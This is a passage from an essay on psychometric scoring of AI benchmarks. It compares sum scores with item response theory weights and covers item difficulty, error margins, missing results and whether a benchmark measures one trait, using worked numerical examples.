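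(o_1 o_2 + o_1 o_3 + o_2 o_3) / (o_1 + o_2 + o_3)

As θ rises, the odds of passing each item rise. The ratio of the probability of two passes to the probability of one pass has the derivative (o_2² + o_2 o_3 + o_3²) / (o_1 + o_2 + o_3)² with respect to o_1, which is positive, so raising the odds on item 1 raises the ratio. By symmetry, so does raising the odds on item 2 or item 3. Two passes therefore become more likely relative to one pass as θ rises, even if the odds on the three items rise by different amounts. By Bayes' rule, two passes are stronger evidence of a high θ than one pass is.

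According to Ünlü (2007), in *A Note on Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score Variable*, Ghurye and Wallace first proved the general result in 1959, as a by-product of broader mathematical work. It became known in psychometrics through Grayson (1988), in *Two-group classification in latent trait theory*, whose long proof also required smooth curves. Huynh (1994), in *A New Proof for Monotone Likelihood Ratio*, dropped that requirement and gave a shorter proof, but Ünlü found a gap in it. The inequality Huynh borrowed applies only when the odds rise on several items at once, whereas the theorem allows a single curve to rise between two trait levels while the others stay flat. Ünlü closed the gap by proving the inequality the theorem needs, using elementary algebra.

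This guarantee is fairly modest because the average trait level can stay the same as the sum score rises. A benchmark of coin flips satisfies the theorem, since every score group has the same average trait level. An evaluator therefore still needs evidence that the items discriminate.

### Three items that seem to contradict the theorem

Two AI models, X and Y, take the same three items as before, with b = 0 and discriminations of 0.5, 1 and 2. X passes only the third item, for a weighted total of 2. Y passes only the first two, for a weighted total of 1.5. Solving the 2PL estimating equation gives θ = +0.19 for X and −0.19 for Y, so the 2PL ranks X above Y although Y has twice as many passes. Yet the 2PL meets every condition of a theorem linking higher sum scores to higher traits.

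The order reverses because a pass on a more discriminating item is stronger evidence of a high trait level. Passing item j instead of failing it multiplies the odds that an AI model is at θ = 1, as opposed to θ = −1, by e^(2a_j). This multiplier is 2.7 for the first item, 7.4 for the second and 54.6 for the third. The first two combine to 20.1, so passing only the third item is stronger evidence than passing both of the others. The multiplier does not depend on difficulty, so the result would be the same if the third item were the easiest of the three.

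The theorem still holds. The table illustrates this with the expected numbers for 10,000 hypothetical AI models at θ = −1 and another 10,000 at θ = 1, all answering these three items.

| Items passed | Sum score | Weighted total | Models at θ = −1 | Models at θ = 1 | Share at θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 4,008 | 121 | 3% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2,431 | 200 | 8% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1,475 | 329 | 18% |
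| 3 (X) | 1 | 2 | 542 | 894 | 62% |
| 1 and 2 (Y) | 2 | 1.5 | 894 | 542 | 38% |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 329 | 1,475 | 82% |
| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 | 200 | 2,431 | 92% |
| All | 3 | 3.5 | 121 | 4,008 | 97% |

Of the AI models with the same row as X, 62% are strong, compared with 38% of those with the same row as Y, so the 2PL is right to rank X above Y. But X and Y are both unusual for their sum scores. Only 24% of the 5,871 AI models with one pass, like X, are strong, compared with 76% of those with two passes, like Y. The theorem is about these groups, and the share of strong AI models does rise with the sum score, from 3% to 24%, 76% and 97%.

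The guarantee is about groups of AI models with the same sum score, but on a real leaderboard such a group may contain one model or none. It is easier to apply as a statement about what an observer should expect. An observer who knows only the sum scores should expect the AI model with more passes to have more of the trait, but may have reason to change that judgement for a particular pair after learning which items each model passed and how well those items discriminate.

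Neither observer can be certain which of two AI models is stronger. If we draw one AI model at random from each of the two middle groups, the one with two passes is stronger in 57% of draws, weaker in 6%, and equally strong in the rest. The 2PL's ranking of X above Y can be wrong in the same way. A random AI model with X's row is stronger than a random one with Y's row 39% of the time and weaker 14%.

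This reversal, like the earlier one of B and D, is only as reliable as the discriminations. If the third item's true discrimination were 1.4, the sum score would have ranked X and Y in the better order. In long tests, even small differences in discrimination allow reversals. With 100 items whose discriminations are evenly spaced from 0.9 to 1.1, an AI model with 50 passes can outrank one with 55, but only if the first passed almost exactly the 50 most discriminating items and the second almost exactly the 55 least discriminating. Such rows almost never occur if the response model is true.

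### How much the sum score wastes

An evaluator who labels each of the same 20,000 AI models strong or weak makes more errors by ignoring the discriminations. A cut-off of two passes gets 15.4% of the labels wrong, compared with 11.9% for a cut-off of 1.75 on the weighted total.

Grayson was originally interested in this kind of task. He showed that when a score has a monotone likelihood ratio, the best way to sort test takers into two groups with it is to use a single cut-off. An evaluator who has only sum scores can therefore assume that a middling score is not a better sign of the trait than a high one.

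For longer tests, there is a convenient formula. If an AI model's trait level is close to the difficulty of all the items, the sum score retains a fraction

(Σ a_j)² / (n Σ a_j²)

of the information in the weighted total, where n is the number of items. With equal numbers of items at 0.5, 1 and 2, this is 3.5² / (3 × 5.25) = 0.78, so a test scored by sum would need about 29% more items to be as precise. With discriminations of 0.8, 1 and 1.2, the fraction is 0.97, and the loss hardly matters.

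Adding items also makes an order that holds on average much more likely to hold for individual AI models. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of each of the three kinds, and two AI models are at θ = −0.15 and θ = 0.15. The sum score puts them in the wrong order about 1.6% of the time, and the weighted total about 0.7% of the time. Sijtsma and colleagues cite a more general result, which William Stout proved in 1990 and which they call the ordinal consistency of the sum score. As the number of items grows, a suitably transformed sum score converges on θ, under conditions that are in some respects weaker than those of the ordering theorem.

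Their illustration of the ordering theorem uses 25 items that follow the 2PL, with difficulties between −2 and 2. Discriminations range from 0.1 to 2.5, so the 2PL gives the most discriminating item 25 times the weight of the least. They drew 100,000 trait levels from a normal distribution, simulated the answers, and plotted the distribution of θ for each of the 26 possible sum scores. The distributions overlap, but their averages rise steadily with the sum score. In a larger run of a million draws, they plotted the share of each sum-score group above every trait level, and none of the 26 curves crossed. The theorem guarantees this order because the simulated data satisfy its assumptions. The illustration shows that the order holds even when discriminations are very unequal, but it can't show whether real items meet the assumptions.

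The calculations above favor the weighted total because they assume that the discriminations are known exactly, which is rarely true. A second simulation makes the more practical comparison between the sum score and an estimated θ. Sijtsma and colleagues generated data from the 2PL, estimated the item parameters and trait levels as an analyst would, and correlated both scores with the true θ. They repeated this 100 times in each condition, varying the test length, sample size and item parameters. In many conditions, the sum score correlated more strongly with the true θ in most of the samples. Where the estimated θ did better, the difference was never large. When the true curves were not logistic, so that the 2PL was the wrong response model, the sum score often had a much higher correlation with the true θ than the estimate did.

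All the simulated items measured a single trait, so McNeish's caution about tests that measure several traits applies here too. Correlation is also a limited criterion, because two scores can correlate almost equally well with θ and still give different results for particular AI models. But the simulation is a good reason not to assume that weighted scores are better in practice. Estimated weights help only if the gain from using the discriminations exceeds the error in estimating them, and that error is larger when few AI models are used for calibration.

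An evaluator can also use IRT without reporting IRT scores. Hemker (2023), in *To a or not to a*, considers exams for which society demands a plain total, even though a model that lets discrimination vary between items fits the answers better than the Rasch model. He uses the better-fitting model to find the total on a new exam that corresponds to the cut-off on an old one, and candidates still receive ordinary totals.

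### Graded answers

In many AI evaluations, a human or another AI model grades answers from 1 to 5, and the score is the sum of the grades. The ordering theorem does not cover these sums. Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1996), in *Polytomous IRT Models and Monotone Likelihood Ratio of the Total Score*, found that the monotone likelihood ratio holds for the partial credit model, an extension of the Rasch model to graded items. It can fail if items differ in discrimination. It can also fail in the graded response model, another standard choice, which gives each grade its own curve for the probability of scoring at least that high.

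That left open whether the weaker property, stochastic ordering of the trait, still holds. Hemker, Sijtsma and colleagues (1997) showed in *Stochastic ordering using the latent trait and the sum score* that it can fail. Their counterexample uses a standard normal trait distribution and two items, each graded from 0 to 3, that follow the graded response model with equal discriminations.

| Sum score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
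|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with above-average trait | 0.165 | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.464 | 0.653 | 0.829 | 0.911 |

Test takers with a sum of 3 are less likely to be above average than those with a sum of 2. An average test taker gets either 0 or full marks (3) on the first item 98% of the time. On the second item, the same test taker is equally likely to get 0, 1 or 2 and almost never gets 3. A sum of 3 therefore nearly always comes from 3 on the first item and 0 on the second, while a sum of 2 nearly always comes from 0 on the first and 2 on the second. The three points on the first item represent a single step up in the trait, so they are weaker evidence of an above-average trait than the two points on the second. This reversal cannot happen in the partial credit model, because every extra point on any item multiplies the likelihood by the same factor, e^θ.

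Hemker and colleagues describe the parameters in their counterexamples as extreme. In another counterexample, the share above average falls only from 0.121 to 0.120 between neighbouring sums. Later simulations by Andries van der Ark, summarized by Sijtsma and colleagues, usually produced the correct order, with small errors between neighbouring or nearly neighbouring scores. McNeish adds that the distortion is greater when there are fewer items and more grades per item. A rubric with four criteria graded from 1 to 10 is therefore riskier than one with fifty criteria graded from 1 to 3. Hemker and colleagues advise anyone who fits one of these response models to check that the order holds at the estimated parameters before taking a higher total as a sign of a higher trait.

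*A note on stochastic ordering of the latent trait* (Van der Ark and Bergsma, 2010) proved a weaker guarantee for a broad class of response models for graded items. If we split test takers at any sum score, the group above the split has the higher trait distribution. We can see why by treating "reached the cut-off" as a single pass/fail item. In all the response models that Hemker and colleagues studied, the probability of reaching a given total never falls as θ rises, so this item has a monotone curve and the ordering theorem applies to it. In the counterexample above, test takers with 3 or more points have higher traits as a group than those with 2 or fewer, even though those with exactly 3 have lower traits as a group than those with exactly 2. An evaluator can therefore defend a single pass mark on a graded rubric more easily than a full ranking.

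Another option is to convert each grade to a pass or a fail, for example by counting 4 and 5 as passes, and then count the passes. The full ordering theorem applies to this count if the chance of getting at least a 4 never falls as θ rises on any item and the theorem's other assumptions hold. However, the count ignores the difference between a 1 and a 3.

Unequal points cause the same problem as grades, even when every criterion is pass/fail. Suppose a rubric has three criteria that follow the Rasch model with equal difficulty, and an expert makes the first worth 3 points and the others worth 1 point each. An AI model can get 3 points only by passing the first criterion alone, and 2 points only by passing the other two. If equal numbers of AI models are at θ = −1 and θ = 1, 27% of those with 3 points are at θ = 1, compared with 73% of those with 2 points. Rubrics with unequal points, like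 HealthBench's, don't have the ordering guarantee that a plain count of passes would have. This does not matter for the checklist claim, since the points are part of the definition. For the trait claim, weighting criteria by importance can make the order worse, because an important criterion may not discriminate well.

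## Does it matter that some items are harder than others?

The ordering theorem requires every AI model to answer the same items, but it does not require the items to be equally hard. A pass rate can therefore be fair even though it counts an easy question as much as a hard one, which critics often object to. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) makes a version of this objection, that accuracy "treats all questions equally". Equal difficulty does matter for the error margin on a fixed test, and differences in difficulty can ruin a comparison between AI models that answered different items.

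### One easy pass or two hard ones

Fang, Oberski and Nguyen (2025), in *PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language Models against Human Populations*, give the most persuasive version of the complaint that pass rates ignore item difficulty. In their example, item A is easy, and items B and C are hard. One test taker passes A and B, and another passes B and C. Their accuracy is the same, but Fang and colleagues hold that the second is more proficient because it passed harder items.

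Suppose the Rasch model holds, item A has a difficulty of −2, and items B and C each have a difficulty of 2. Both test takers passed B, so only their results on A and C can differ. The table shows the probability of each result for an AI model at θ = 1 divided by the probability for one at θ = −1.

| Item | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| A (b = −2) | 1.30 | 0.176 |
| C (b = 2) | 5.67 | 0.767 |

The argument is right that passing C is much better evidence of a high trait level than passing A, which even weak models usually pass. But the test taker who passed C also failed A, and failing such an easy item is strong evidence of a low trait level. Multiplying the values for the pass and the fail gives 5.67 × 0.176 = 1.00 for this test taker, and 1.30 × 0.767 = 1.00 for the one who passed A and failed C. The two rows are equally good evidence, and the Rasch estimate is 2.03 for both.

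As with X and Y earlier, an AI model's gain from passing an item instead of failing it does not depend on the item's difficulty. For every Rasch item, the "pass" entry is 7.39 times the "fail" entry.

*Exploring the relationship between optimal methods of item scoring and selection* (Benton, 2018) compared several ways of scoring 515 school exams from Cambridge Assessment, each with at least 5,000 candidates. Every candidate had to attempt every item, so for the study's purposes Rasch scores would have given exactly the same results as adding up the marks. Benton therefore did not run a separate Rasch analysis.

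Rasch analysts still treat passing a hard item and failing an easy one as a sign that something other than the trait affected the answers. One way they check for this is the outfit statistic. To compute it, they square the gap between each result and its expected value, divide by the variance of the result, and average over the items. The statistic's expected value is about 1. On a test of just A and C, an AI model with one pass has an estimated θ of 0. Its outfit is 0.14 if it passed A and 7.39 if it passed C. *3PL IRT or Rasch?* recommends this statistic for finding lucky guesses. For an AI model, a high value could also be due to a leaked hard question or a wrong answer key. An evaluator can investigate those possibilities without changing the score.

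### Discrimination can look like difficulty

The 2PL weights each item by its discrimination. Birnbaum noted in his 1968 chapter *Some Latent Trait Models* that the weighted total does not depend on the items' difficulties. The table below gives the estimates for Fang's two test takers when one item discriminates better than the others, and also when all three items can be guessed.

| Item parameters | θ after passing A and B | θ after passing B and C |
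|---|---|---|
| All a = 1 (Rasch) | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| Easy item A has a = 1.5 | 2.01 | 0.95 |
| Hard item C has a = 1.5 | 1.72 | 2.33 |
| All a = 1, all c = 0.25 | 1.41 | No finite estimate |

Passing two hard items ranks above passing an easy item and a hard one only in the third row, where the hard item discriminates better. If the easy item discriminates better, the order reverses.

According to the course chapter *Partial Credit Models*, many test writers say they set an item's maximum mark by its difficulty. The chapter advises them to use discrimination instead. In its example, about 5,000 students in the 2018 PISA survey rated how well informed they were about seven global issues, such as migration and hunger. The seven questions were similarly difficult, but in a 2PL analysis the top rating was worth 7.65 points on one question and 4.01 on another. Items of equal difficulty may therefore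 need different weights. In this case the weights made little practical difference, raising reliability from 0.86 to 0.88.

Difficulty and discrimination are easy to confuse when hard items happen to discriminate better. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) fitted the 3PL to the results of more than 3,000 language models. They describe two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning. One did better on the harder questions and received a θ of 1.2, while the other did better on the easier questions and received 0.6. They conclude that passing hard items is strong evidence of high ability and that passing easy items adds little.

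They also mention that the harder questions were more discriminating, which is probably the real explanation. WinoGrande questions have two options, so take c = 0.5 and an AI model at θ = 1. An easy item with b = −2 and discrimination a = 1 has a weight of 0.98. A harder item with b = 1 has a weight of 0.67 if a = 1, but 1.33 if a = 2. By the same reasoning, the second model would rank first on a benchmark whose easy questions discriminated best.

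### Guessing makes hard passes count for less

The last row of the table is the worst case for the argument about hard items. Once guessing is possible, the AI model that failed A and passed B and C has no finite estimate, because lowering its θ always makes its answers more likely. Someone who fails a very easy question and passes two very hard ones probably guessed both hard ones correctly.

With c = 0.25, passing C is only 1.58 times as likely at θ = 1 as at θ = −1, compared with 5.67 times without guessing. For A, the ratio falls much less, from 1.30 to 1.21. The "fail" entries stay the same, since a lucky guess can't produce a fail. The ratios for passing C and failing A now multiply to 0.28, and those for passing A and failing C to 0.93, so the evidence for θ = 1 over θ = −1 is stronger for the AI model that passed the easy item.

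In the estimating equation for the 3PL, an item's weight, a_j (P_j − c_j) / (P_j (1 − c_j)), falls as the item gets harder. For an AI model at θ = 0 and items with a = 1 and c = 0.25, the weight is 0.97 at b = −2, 0.80 at b = 0 and 0.35 at b = 2. Greater discrimination cannot raise the weight at b = 2 above 0.36, because a steeper curve is also closer to its floor two units below the item's difficulty. For a stronger AI model, at θ = 2, the weight of the item with a = 1 and b = 2 rises to 0.80, because a pass is then more likely to reflect the trait.

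Psychometricians have worked with such weights since at least 1967, when Lord's *An Analysis of the Verbal Scholastic Aptitude Test* included optimum scoring weights in an application of Birnbaum's three-parameter model (3PL). Fang and colleagues also used the 3PL for 48 multiple-choice items among the 88 mathematics items they gave to language models. On those items, their scoring runs counter to their example. They used the 2PL for their 30 open-ended pass/fail items, and difficulty doesn't affect the weights in that model.

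It is less clear whether the discount for guessing is fair. Chiu and Camilli (2013) point out in *Comment on 3PL IRT Adjustment for Guessing* that the 3PL's implicit adjustment could raise problems of equity. One problem is that c is a property of the item, although guessing is done by people, and some guess more readily than others, as Partchev (2004) observes in *A visual guide to item response theory*. AI models probably differ in this way too. If a model that declines to answer when unsure passes a hard item because it knows the answer, it gets the same discount as a model that always picks an option. An evaluator who can see which models decline has better information about guessing than the 3PL uses.

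### The binomial error formula

Equal difficulty does have one use. If every item has the same response curve, an AI model's sum score on n items has a binomial distribution with variance nP(1 − P), where P is the chance of passing any one item. The usual standard error of a pass rate p, √(p(1 − p)/n), comes from this variance.

When difficulties differ, the AI model is tossing n different coins. If the answers are independent given θ, the variance of the sum score is

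Σ P_j (1 − P_j) = n p̄(1 − p̄) − Σ (P_j − p̄)²

where p̄ is the average chance of passing. The last term is never negative, so on a fixed set of items the binomial formula is too large unless all the chances are equal.

Suppose an AI model at θ = 0 answers five Rasch items with difficulties of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Its chances of passing them are 0.88, 0.73, 0.50, 0.27 and 0.12, which average 0.50. The binomial formula gives a variance of 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 for the number of items passed, but the true variance is 0.85. With 20 items at each difficulty, 100 in all, the 95% margin on the pass rate is 8.1 points, while the binomial formula gives 9.8. In the extreme case, an AI model that is certain to pass 50 items and certain to fail the other 50 scores 50% every time, yet the binomial formula still gives a margin of almost 10 points.

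The binomial margin is still correct if the evaluator draws the 100 items at random from a large pool and wants to estimate the pass rate in the whole pool, even if difficulties differ widely. The score then also depends on how many easy items happened to be drawn, which adds back exactly the variance that the fixed test leaves out. In the five-item example, that variance is 0.40, which brings the total back to 1.25. The binomial formula overstates how much the score would vary on new items with the same difficulties as the old ones.

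Most leaderboard readers want to compare AI models, and for comparisons the smaller error is usually the relevant one. If two models answer the same randomly drawn items, an easy draw raises both scores, and most of its effect cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. For two models near θ = 0 on the 100 items, the standard error of the difference is about 5.8 points. Treating their scores as two separate binomial results gives 7.1 points, which could hide a real difference. These figures all assume local independence, and the true error can be much larger if models tend to pass or fail groups of related items together.

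An evaluator who wants to measure a wide range of AI models should use items of varying difficulty. Partchev gives the standard error of a Rasch estimate as 1/√(Σ P_j(1 − P_j)). The table compares five items that all have b = 0 with the five whose b values are spread from −2 to 2.

| Trait level of the AI model | Standard error of θ, all items at b = 0 | Standard error of θ, items from −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
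| 0 | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 2.10 | 1.64 |

A benchmark whose items are all equally hard is most precise for AI models whose ability matches that difficulty. It is less precise for a strong model, because passing nearly every item gives little information about how strong the model is. Spreading the difficulties makes the benchmark somewhat less precise in the middle of the scale and more precise at the ends. This is often worthwhile, because new AI models tend to be stronger than the ones the benchmark's designers had in mind.

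### When AI models answer different items

The comparisons so far have all been between AI models that took the same test. If models answer different sets of items, an evaluator cannot rank them by pass rate without knowing that the sets were about equally hard.

Suppose one AI model passes 73% of a set of Rasch items with difficulty b = −1, and another passes 50% of a set with b = 1. The log-odds of 73% are about 1, so the first model's θ is about −1 + 1 = 0. The log-odds of 50% are 0, so the second model's θ is 1 + 0 = 1, which is higher than the first model's despite the lower pass rate.

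Some evaluations, such as the adaptive tests of Hofmann and colleagues, deliberately give weaker models easier items. Under the 2PL, an item is most informative when a model has a 50% chance of passing it. A perfectly matched test would therefore leave every model with a pass rate near 50%, making pass rates almost useless for ranking the models.

Hofmann and colleagues write that a correct answer to an easy item affects the ability estimate differently from a correct answer to a difficult one. This is true when a new item is added to a test, but it would be misleading for a fixed Rasch test. An added item pulls the estimate up or down by x_j − P_j, the gap between the result and its expected value. For an AI model at θ = 0, a pass on an item at b = 2 contributes +0.88 and a failure −0.12. At b = −2, a pass contributes +0.12 and a failure −0.88. A model that receives the hard item can therefore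 gain a lot and lose little, and the reverse holds for the easy item. These differences cancel when all the models face both items.

An evaluator can use the θ from an adaptive test to predict the AI model's pass rate on the full benchmark. Li and colleagues did this for HellaSwag, another commonsense test, using an average of 41 out of 5,600 items per model. Their predictions were off by an average of 2.0 percentage points. On WinoGrande, with 70 items per model, they were off by 4.8 points. Predictions from 100 randomly chosen items were nearly as good, with average errors of 2.4 points on HellaSwag and 4.9 on WinoGrande. The adaptive tests needed fewer items, but random selection was already enough to prevent any model from getting a systematically easier test.

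### Kang's simulations of missing results

More often, the items differ between systems because results are missing. Developers test their systems on different benchmarks, and someone later averages whatever is available. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, simulated this in four settings and compared plain averages with the 2PL. Kang scored each method by the rank correlation between its ordering of the systems and the true order, which is 1 when every system is ranked correctly. Each figure below is an average over 20 runs.

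| Simulated setting | Share of results available | Range of difficulties | Rank correlation, plain average | Rank correlation, 2PL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 language models, 8 language tasks | 100% | 1.61 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 drugs, 6 hospitals | 65% | 2.50 | 0.922 | 0.996 |
| 10 self-driving systems, 6 environments | 60% | 2.50 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| 8 security products, 6 types of attack | 67% | 3.50 | 0.809 | 1.000 |

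With complete results, the average ranked all 12 language models correctly, even though the tasks varied in difficulty and their discriminations ranged from 1.08 to 3.21. In the security setting, it moved one product from third place to first and another from second to fifth.

Kang then varied the share of missing results from 0 to 70% and the range of difficulties from 0.5 to 5, with ten systems and ten items. The rank correlation for averages fell as low as 0.24 when the gaps depended on difficulty, but never below 0.77 when they were random. The 2PL's average rank correlation stayed at 0.993 or above even when the gaps depended on difficulty. Missing results therefore distort averages most when some systems lack results on the hard items and others lack results on the easy ones.

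Random gaps also matter less on large benchmarks. With the five difficulties used earlier, the expected pass rate of an AI model at θ = 0 varies with which items it happens to answer. The standard deviation is about 16 percentage points for three random items, but less than one point for 1,000.

These simulations don't show how large the 2PL's advantage would be on real leaderboards. Kang generated the data from the 2PL and acknowledges that this favours methods that model difficulty. Kang also chose the missing results to make averages misleading. Each of the three incomplete settings included a mediocre system tested only on easy items and an excellent one tested mainly on hard items. Each result in the table's four settings came from 200 to 1,000 trials, so noise had little effect on the 2PL's estimates. The simulations show convincingly that averages can fail and that a correct response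 model can fix the problem, but they provide no evidence about how well a wrong model would do.

Item response theory can correct for difficulty because it estimates how hard each item is from other systems' answers. If most systems fail an item, one that passes it gets credit for passing a hard item, and items that a system never attempted drop out of its likelihood. This requires overlap between the items that different systems answer. Suppose one group of AI models answers only the first half of the items and another group answers only the second half. Adding 1 to the second group's trait levels and to the difficulties of its items would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers can't show which group is stronger. A program might still return a single ranking, but the comparison between the groups would come from its prior assumptions about them.

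The reason results are missing also matters. IRT can correct for difficulty if a developer decides in advance to run only easy benchmarks, but it can't correct for the developer running many benchmarks and publishing only the good results. Suppose an AI model at θ = 0 takes ten sets of ten Rasch items, all with b = 0, and its developer publishes the five best results. The published pass rate will be about 62% on average, which corresponds to a θ of nearly 0.5. This estimate is too high even though the item difficulties are correct, because the developer left out the five worst results.

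Kang recommends IRT when fewer than 95% of results are available or when difficulties vary widely. The second condition seems unnecessary for a ranking, because in Kang's own tests with complete data, the rank correlation for averages stayed above 0.95 whatever the range of difficulties.

A simpler remedy for missing results is to compare AI models only on the items they have all answered. In the security simulation, the best product and the mediocre one had only one type of attack in common, basic phishing, on which their true success rates were 98% and 41%. With so little overlap, this remedy discards most of the data, and a well-fitting response model would make better use of it. But if two AI models have answered several thousand of the same questions, an evaluator can rank them by pass rate on those questions without knowing how hard the questions are.

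## One trait or several: unidimensionality

Suppose a benchmark for caution has ten criteria. An AI model passes five by refusing harmful requests and the other five by answering harmless requests that sound harmful. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything would both score 50%, even though they respond differently to every request.

Two traits are enough to describe this benchmark. Discernment, D, is how well an AI model tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Strictness, R, is how readily it refuses requests of either kind. Let the log-odds of passing be D + R on a harmful request and D − R on a harmless one.

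| AI model | D | R | Chance of passing, harmful | Chance of passing, harmless | Expected pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses nearly everything | 0 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Answers nearly everything | 0 | −5 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Discerning and balanced | 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| More discerning but strict | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The last model is the most discerning of the four, but it refuses half the harmless requests and scores 13 points lower than the balanced model. The ordering theorem doesn't rule this out, because the theorem assumes a single trait.

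### The definition

A set of items is unidimensional in a population of AI models if we can give each model one number, θ, for which local independence and monotonicity hold.

Without monotonicity, a single θ could fit almost any set of answers. *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales* (2024) gives an example with one mathematics item and one reading item. Suppose θ is 1 for people who pass neither item, 2 for those who pass only mathematics, 3 for those who pass both, and 4 for those who pass only reading. This θ reproduces every answer, but the chance of passing the mathematics item rises and then falls as θ increases, so a higher θ doesn't mean more of any trait.

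Real tests rarely meet the definition of unidimensionality exactly. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) therefore uses a weaker standard, essential unidimensionality, which allows minor traits beside one dominant trait. The analyst measures how much pairs of items still vary together among test takers with the same trait score. One index of this, DETECT, should be below 0.20.

### High correlations are not enough

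A test can be exactly unidimensional even when its items correlate weakly, though unidimensionality is easily confused with a high average correlation between items. For example, if six items depend on one trait, each with a loading of 0.4, every correlation between them is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The first principal component, the weighted sum that captures the most variance, then explains only 30% of the total.

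Now suppose six items form two groups of three, with correlations of 0.8 within each group and 0.5 between groups. The average correlation is 0.62 and the first component explains 68% of the variance, but one factor cannot produce these correlations. With a single factor, the correlation between items i and j is λ_i λ_j, so r₁₂ × r₄₅ must equal r₁₄ × r₂₅. Items 1 and 2 are in one group and items 4 and 5 in the other, so the first product is 0.64 and the second is 0.25.

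Correlations also depend on which AI models are in the sample. In the refuse-or-answer example, if discernment and strictness are independent, the correlation between the log-odds of passing a harmful and a harmless criterion is

(variance of D − variance of R) / (variance of D + variance of R)

The same criteria can produce different correlations in different samples of models. If the variance of D is four times that of R, the correlation is 0.6, which looks like good evidence for a single trait of caution. If the variances are equal, the correlation is 0, and if the models are all equally discerning, it is −1.

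### How to check, and what the checks miss

The simplest check is to look for negative correlations between items, which a single trait rules out. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) uses a version of it to find faulty items, such as those with a wrong answer key. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2016) also show, in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*, that under a one-factor model the correlation between two items must get weaker when the analyst holds all the other items constant.

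The two-group test above passes both checks. Its correlations are all positive, and holding the other four items constant lowers them from 0.8 to 0.42 within a group and from 0.5 to 0.03 between groups. Passing a check is therefore weak evidence that a test measures a single trait, although failing one is good evidence that it doesn't.

Exploratory factor analysis looks for the smallest number of factors that reproduces the correlations. Parallel analysis, a common way to choose that number, computes the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix, which are the variances of its successive components. It keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce. Of the fit indices used earlier for the pupils' test scores, RMSEA measures the misfit per degree of freedom, and CFI measures the improvement over a model in which no items correlate.

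These methods can disagree. The table below shows their results for the two-group test and for a noisier test. In the noisier test, three items measure one trait and three measure an unrelated one, all with loadings of 0.3. The fit indices are for a one-factor model with unlimited data.

| | Two related traits, precise items | Two unrelated traits, noisy items |
|---|---|---|
| Correlations within and between groups | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.09 and 0 |
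| Factors that parallel analysis usually keeps with 100 AI models | 1 | 0 |
| RMSEA (good: 0.06 or less) | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| CFI (good: 0.95 or more) | 0.7 | 0.5 |

In the first test, the two traits overlap so much that the second eigenvalue is only 1.1. Random data often give 1.2 or 1.3, so parallel analysis misses the second trait, but the fit indices detect it easily. In the second test, RMSEA indicates acceptable fit for a single factor even though the two traits are uncorrelated. The items are so noisy that the correlations between them are small, and a one-factor model can misfit small correlations only slightly. This is a realistic danger because single pass/fail items are often noisy.

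Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) found something similar with real benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, they tested six factor structures on item-level answers from more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combines six benchmarks. A single general factor had an RMSEA of 0.06, which meets the usual standard, but they still rejected strict unidimensionality because pairs of items shared variation that the general factor did not explain. The structure with the best RMSEA, 0.04, was also one of the worst at predicting held-out answers. Flexible structures fitted well even after they randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, so a good fit doesn't show that the benchmarks' names describe the traits.

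Pass/fail data add another problem because the usual correlation between two items depends on their difficulty. Suppose 90% of AI models pass an easy item, 10% pass a hard one, and every model that passes the hard item also passes the easy one. These results fit a single trait perfectly, but the correlation between the items is only 0.11. A factor analysis of such correlations can put easy and hard items on separate factors even when they measure the same trait. Analysts often use the tetrachoric correlation instead, which assumes that a normally distributed variable underlies each item.

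In *Refactor Analysis* (2026), Hardy estimated one number for each respondent and one for each item in 200 public pass/fail datasets, then used these numbers to reconstruct the answers. The usual measures of unidimensionality were only weakly related to how well the numbers reconstructed the answers. Both ordinary and tetrachoric correlations overstated how unidimensional the data were.

Multidimensional IRT avoids correlations and models the answers directly. With two traits, the response curve becomes

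P = 1 / (1 + e^−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + k))

where a₁ and a₂ are the item's discriminations on the two traits and k sets how easy it is. In the refuse-or-answer example, harmful requests have discriminations of 1 and 1 on D and R, and harmless requests have 1 and −1. An analyst can fit one, two or three traits and see which version best predicts the answers of AI models left out of the fit.

This approach needs many AI models, and it doesn't settle what the traits are. We could replace D and R with "refusing harmful requests" (D + R) and "answering harmless requests" (D − R) without changing any probability. The data can show that two numbers are necessary, but the analyst decides whether to call them discernment and strictness.

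### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this question for safety benchmarks, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. They gave eight benchmarks to 192 language models and scored each response 1 if it was the one the benchmark rewards. The models with published weights ranged from about 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters. After they dropped items that every model passed or every model failed, 5,067 items remained.

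They fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark, with priors to keep the item values from becoming extreme. This gave each AI model eight values of θ. They then factor-analysed these values for the 134 models that had a valid score on every item.

| Factors | Variance explained | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | RMSEA 0.32 |
| 2 | 69% | CFI 0.88 |
| 3 | 77% | CFI 0.97 |

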